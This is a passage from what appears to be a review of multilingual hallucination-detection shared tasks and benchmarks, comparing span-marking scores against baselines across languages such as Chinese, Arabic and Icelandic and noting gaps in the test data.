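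SHROOM-Visions, the 2026 round on images, returned to marking spans but covered only English, French, Italian and Chinese. Chinese had the highest scores and English the lowest, nearly the reverse of what the leads in Mu-SHROOM would suggest. The baseline again explains much of this. Many answers in these data contain no error, so marking nothing earns an IoU of 0.26 in Chinese, 0.17 in French and 0.16 in English. The best systems scored 0.53, 0.51 and 0.49. Their leads over this baseline were nearly equal as a share of the largest possible lead, at 37 per cent in Chinese, 42 in French and 39 in English. Vázquez and colleagues likewise suspect that whatever limits the systems is largely independent of language.

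The organisers translated and post-edited the answers with human-written errors for all four languages. These answers come closest to a parallel test set for marking spans, but all four languages are high-resource.

Other shared tasks have focused on a single language. Vázquez and colleagues cite ViHallu, a 2025 challenge in Vietnamese, and IslamicEval 2025, in which systems had to find and correct false quotations from the Qur'an and Hadith in Arabic. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest of these tasks, HalluScoring, which is also in Arabic. Thirteen teams took part. In the detection task, they had to label whole answers using fine-tuned models of at most 13 billion parameters, without searching for a reference.

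The best system ranked a hallucinated answer above a sound one 77 per cent of the time, both for new questions and for answers from models absent from the training data. This result, obtained without references and with only small models, is little evidence of what a prompted detector could do in Arabic. One of the two source datasets, HalluTruthQA, contains character-level spans and written explanations for its hallucinated answers. The shared task didn't use them, but a developer could test an Arabic span detector on them. All 4,000 answers in the dataset come from one model, Fanar, so this test would have the same problem as the Hindi part of Mu-SHROOM.

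For many more languages, the available data measure how often models hallucinate. In *BHRAM-IL*, Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models questions in Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia and English and scored the answers, but did not test detectors. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) came closer to span marking by generating artificial hallucinations in 215 languages and training detectors that label tokens in 30 European languages.

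With these detectors, Thoresen and Smart compared five models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic and found more hallucinations in the lower-resource languages, especially Icelandic. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, up to 60 per cent of answers contained at least one hallucination. A detector that works poorly in Icelandic could produce the same result by marking correct words as hallucinated. A few hundred Icelandic answers with human-marked spans would show how much of the difference comes from the answering models and how much from the detector.
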